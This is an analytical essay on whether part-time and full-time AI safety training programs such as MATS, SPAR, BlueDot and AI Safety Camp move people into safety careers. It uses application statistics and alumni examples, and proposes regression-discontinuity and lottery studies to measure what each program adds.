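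Even if everyone replied, a fair ranking of the formats would have to subtract the share of each program's participants who would have entered safety work anyway. For part-time programs, there are two rough estimates of the share who entered because of the program, BlueDot's 6% and the 8% for AI Safety Camp. Arb Research looked for an equivalent figure for MATS and similar programs and couldn't find one.

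### Do part-time programs help people get into full-time ones?

Some people do a part-time program before a full-time one, so part-time programs could matter a great deal even if few people go straight from them to a job. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* analyzed more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships. Of the 218 people from MATS, 13 had moved directly between MATS and SPAR and nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp. The counts include moves in both directions, but even if all 22 did the part-time program first, they were only about 10% of the MATS group. The true figure may be higher, since people don't always list part-time projects on public profiles, and SPAR has grown a great deal since many of the MATS group applied.

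The summer 2026 MATS application form asked applicants to tick the kinds of AI safety engagement they had had, such as a structured course or a research program. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* tests whether the number of boxes ticked predicts success, meaning that at least one stream ranked the applicant. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, being ranked isn't the same as receiving an offer, because cohort size limits the number of offers.

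Predicting which applicants were ranked from the number of boxes they ticked gives an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.525. This is the probability of correctly identifying the ranked applicant in a random pair, one ranked and one unranked, by choosing whoever ticked more boxes and tossing a coin if they tied. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The uncertainty interval runs from 0.501 to 0.547, so there may be a slight effect. Among the 791 empirical-track applicants who reached the mentors, the AUC was 0.518, which is indistinguishable from chance.

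Ties make the measure look a little weaker than it is. If six pairs in ten tied, which is plausible when people tick only a few boxes, the ranked applicant would have the higher count in about 56% of the remaining pairs, which is still a small advantage. The number of years that people had been engaged with AI safety had an AUC of 0.597. The best of the three measures, with an AUC of 0.646, was a question that asked applicants to put AI risks in order, which MATS scored against a reference ordering. Streams ranked 15.1% of the top-scoring fifth of applicants on this question and 3.8% of the bottom fifth. An introductory course might well improve someone's answer, but MATS didn't test that.

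The number of boxes an applicant ticked can't show whether part-time research helps, because a full-time research program gets the same tick as a part-time one. The count also doesn't reflect how much research someone did, since a person who spent a year on one serious project would tick one box and a person who had dabbled in three areas would tick three. MATS did ask which courses and programs people had done, but a mistake in the form swapped the two follow-up questions, so applicants who ticked "research program" were asked about courses and vice versa. MATS considers those answers unreliable except for people who ticked both boxes. A comparison of SPAR alumni with other applicants would have to start with that smaller group.

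### Returning applicants

MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that in summer 2026, streams ranked 15.2% of the 567 returning applicants and 6.2% of the 1,633 new ones. Having applied before predicts being ranked with an AUC of about 0.61, compared with 0.525 for the number of boxes ticked.

At least half of the returning applicants' advantage on the empirical track arose when mentors ranked applicants, although MATS attributes most of the gap to the early stages of selection. Returning applicants were about 1.6 times as likely as new ones to reach the mentors. Streams then ranked 25.9% of the returning applicants and 14.6% of the new ones, even though the two groups had almost the same average score by then (2.51 and 2.44). MATS describes this as a much narrower gap, and the ratio does fall from 2.4 to 1.8, but the difference grows from 9 to 11 percentage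 points.

So mentors preferred returning applicants for reasons that the scores mostly didn't reflect. Returning applicants may have done more research since their last application, perhaps at SPAR or AI Safety Camp. But MATS suggests that people who hadn't improved may not have reapplied, which would leave a stronger group, and that returning applicants may write better applications. The form recorded only whether people had applied before, so it didn't distinguish someone who had done two SPAR projects since being turned down from someone who had only rewritten an essay.

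A part-time project could also help by giving applicants experience in the subfield they apply to. For the empirical track, MATS multiplied each applicant's research skills score by 1 if their experience directly matched the streams they had applied to, by 0.85 if it was in a neighboring area, and by 0.6 if it was distant. The adjusted score made up half of the total, so someone with a 3 for research skills would get 1.5 points toward the total with directly relevant experience and 0.9 with distant experience. That difference of 0.6 is larger than the average gap of 0.42 between returning and new applicants. For a physicist or a software engineer, a single SPAR project in the right subfield might be enough to raise the multiplier.

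A part-time mentor can also provide a reference. MATS reports that a reference from someone at an AI safety organization predicted selection better than any other type of reference. It also recommends that reviewers keep looking at applicants' publications, because these were the most consistent signal across cohorts. A SPAR project can give someone both a reference and a paper, but people who already have these are also more likely to get into SPAR, so the data don't show that SPAR produced them.

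Success in the MATS selection process does not necessarily mean that someone will be a good researcher. Across three cohorts, scores on a general programming test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated their work. Application data of all kinds explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' ratings.

### Three careers

Skylar worked as a data analyst for the Seattle Mariners, a baseball team, for seven years. According to MATS's staff biographies, he took BlueDot courses, participated in AI Safety Camp, changed careers in 2025 and is now a research manager at MATS. He could do both programs without first giving up his job, and neither his statistics degree nor his work in baseball pointed toward AI safety. Of the three careers described here, his is the most likely to have depended on part-time programs.

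Naci Cankaya, who has a master's degree in physics, studied the supply chains for AI hardware at SPAR, then continued at MATS with a different mentor. MATS lists him as working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, on ways to check whether countries are keeping agreements about AI. Both programs contributed to the same line of research, so it is hard to divide the credit between them, and either one would count him as a success in a survey.

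Rich's career shows why the baseline matters. He learned about AI safety through 80,000 Hours four months into a physics PhD, which he left in early 2018 to become a software engineer. He took the alignment course in 2024, went to a machine learning bootcamp called ML4Good and then to MATS in 2025, and is now also a research manager at MATS. He had been interested in the field for at least six years before the course, so in a follow-up like BlueDot's, he would belong with the 85 who were already planning to enter the field. The course may have prompted him to act on an interest he already had.

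Two of the three now help run a training program instead of doing research. This isn't unusual, as at least eight MATS staff members mention in their biographies that they took a BlueDot course. Running these programs is full-time safety work by most definitions, and the programs need good staff. But if many alumni take such jobs, the number working in safety can be high even when few become researchers. BlueDot doesn't say how many of its 123 alumni do research.

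Some part-time alumni also become researchers. Lucius Bushnaq, who said AI Safety Camp had been pivotal for him, was a research scientist at Apollo Research when Arb Research assessed the camp. Rai Pokorny went from software engineering at Google to OpenAI's Superalignment team after attending, but Arb thought the camp had probably played a smaller part in his career.

### A study that would settle it

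Organizers could estimate what a program adds by following applicants who narrowly missed a place as carefully as those who narrowly got one. The two groups are nearly the same at the start, so a later difference between them would mostly reflect the program. When a score decides who gets in, economists call this a regression discontinuity study.

The MATS score cutoff seems a poor basis for comparing similar people who did and did not take part, because scoring just above it made hardly any difference to who got in. In summer 2026, MATS sent roughly the 600 highest-scoring applicants on to mentors. Applicants ranked 590th and 610th were very similar, but the mentors ranked almost nobody from the lowest-scoring tenths of the group they saw, so people just above the cutoff almost never got a place. According to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, three other routes also let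 some people through with scores below the cutoff, which would blur the comparison further.

MATS could more usefully compare the 63 people on its summer 2026 waitlist with the 63 lowest-ranked people who received offers. Groups of this size would give it an 80% chance of detecting a large effect, a difference of about 24 percentage points in the share who later worked in the field. Combining three rounds, or one year at the new pace, would lower the detectable difference to about 14 points.

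A study of SPAR would need more people because SPAR's effect is probably smaller. If 5% of people who narrowly miss a place find full-time safety work within two years, and SPAR raises this to 10%, detecting the difference would take about 430 people in each group. If each of the 137 mentors in spring 2026 had named the last person they accepted and the first they turned down, that round would have given 137 pairs, so the study would need just over three rounds of that size. It would be better still if SPAR chose at random whenever a mentor couldn't decide between two candidates, because this would remove the remaining selection effect. There must be many such cases, since SPAR has ten applicants for every place.

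Both programs would have to use the same definition of safety work and search for everyone after the same length of time. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* lists the share of alumni still in the field after one, two and three years as an open question, and the searches could sensibly be done at those intervals. Kairos is testing Talent Commons, a shared database of consenting program participants and job applicants, and hopes to use it to track the effects of training programs. If it also included people who were turned down, the follow-up would take very little work. Some people would not consent, and the organizers would still have to look for them elsewhere.

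These studies would show how much each program helps the people at the edge of getting in, but MATS's borderline applicants are probably stronger than SPAR's. To compare the formats on the same pool of applicants, MATS could offer a part-time remote project with a mentor to a random half of its waitlist. Comparing the two halves would show the effect of the part-time project, and comparing the half that wasn't offered it with the last people to get a full-time place would show roughly the effect of MATS. Detecting a 15-point difference between the halves would take about 170 people in each, or two years of waitlists at the current size. Almost everyone on a MATS waitlist is willing to work full-time, though, so the results would leave out people who can't leave a job or a family. For them, a lottery among SPAR's applicants would be the better test.
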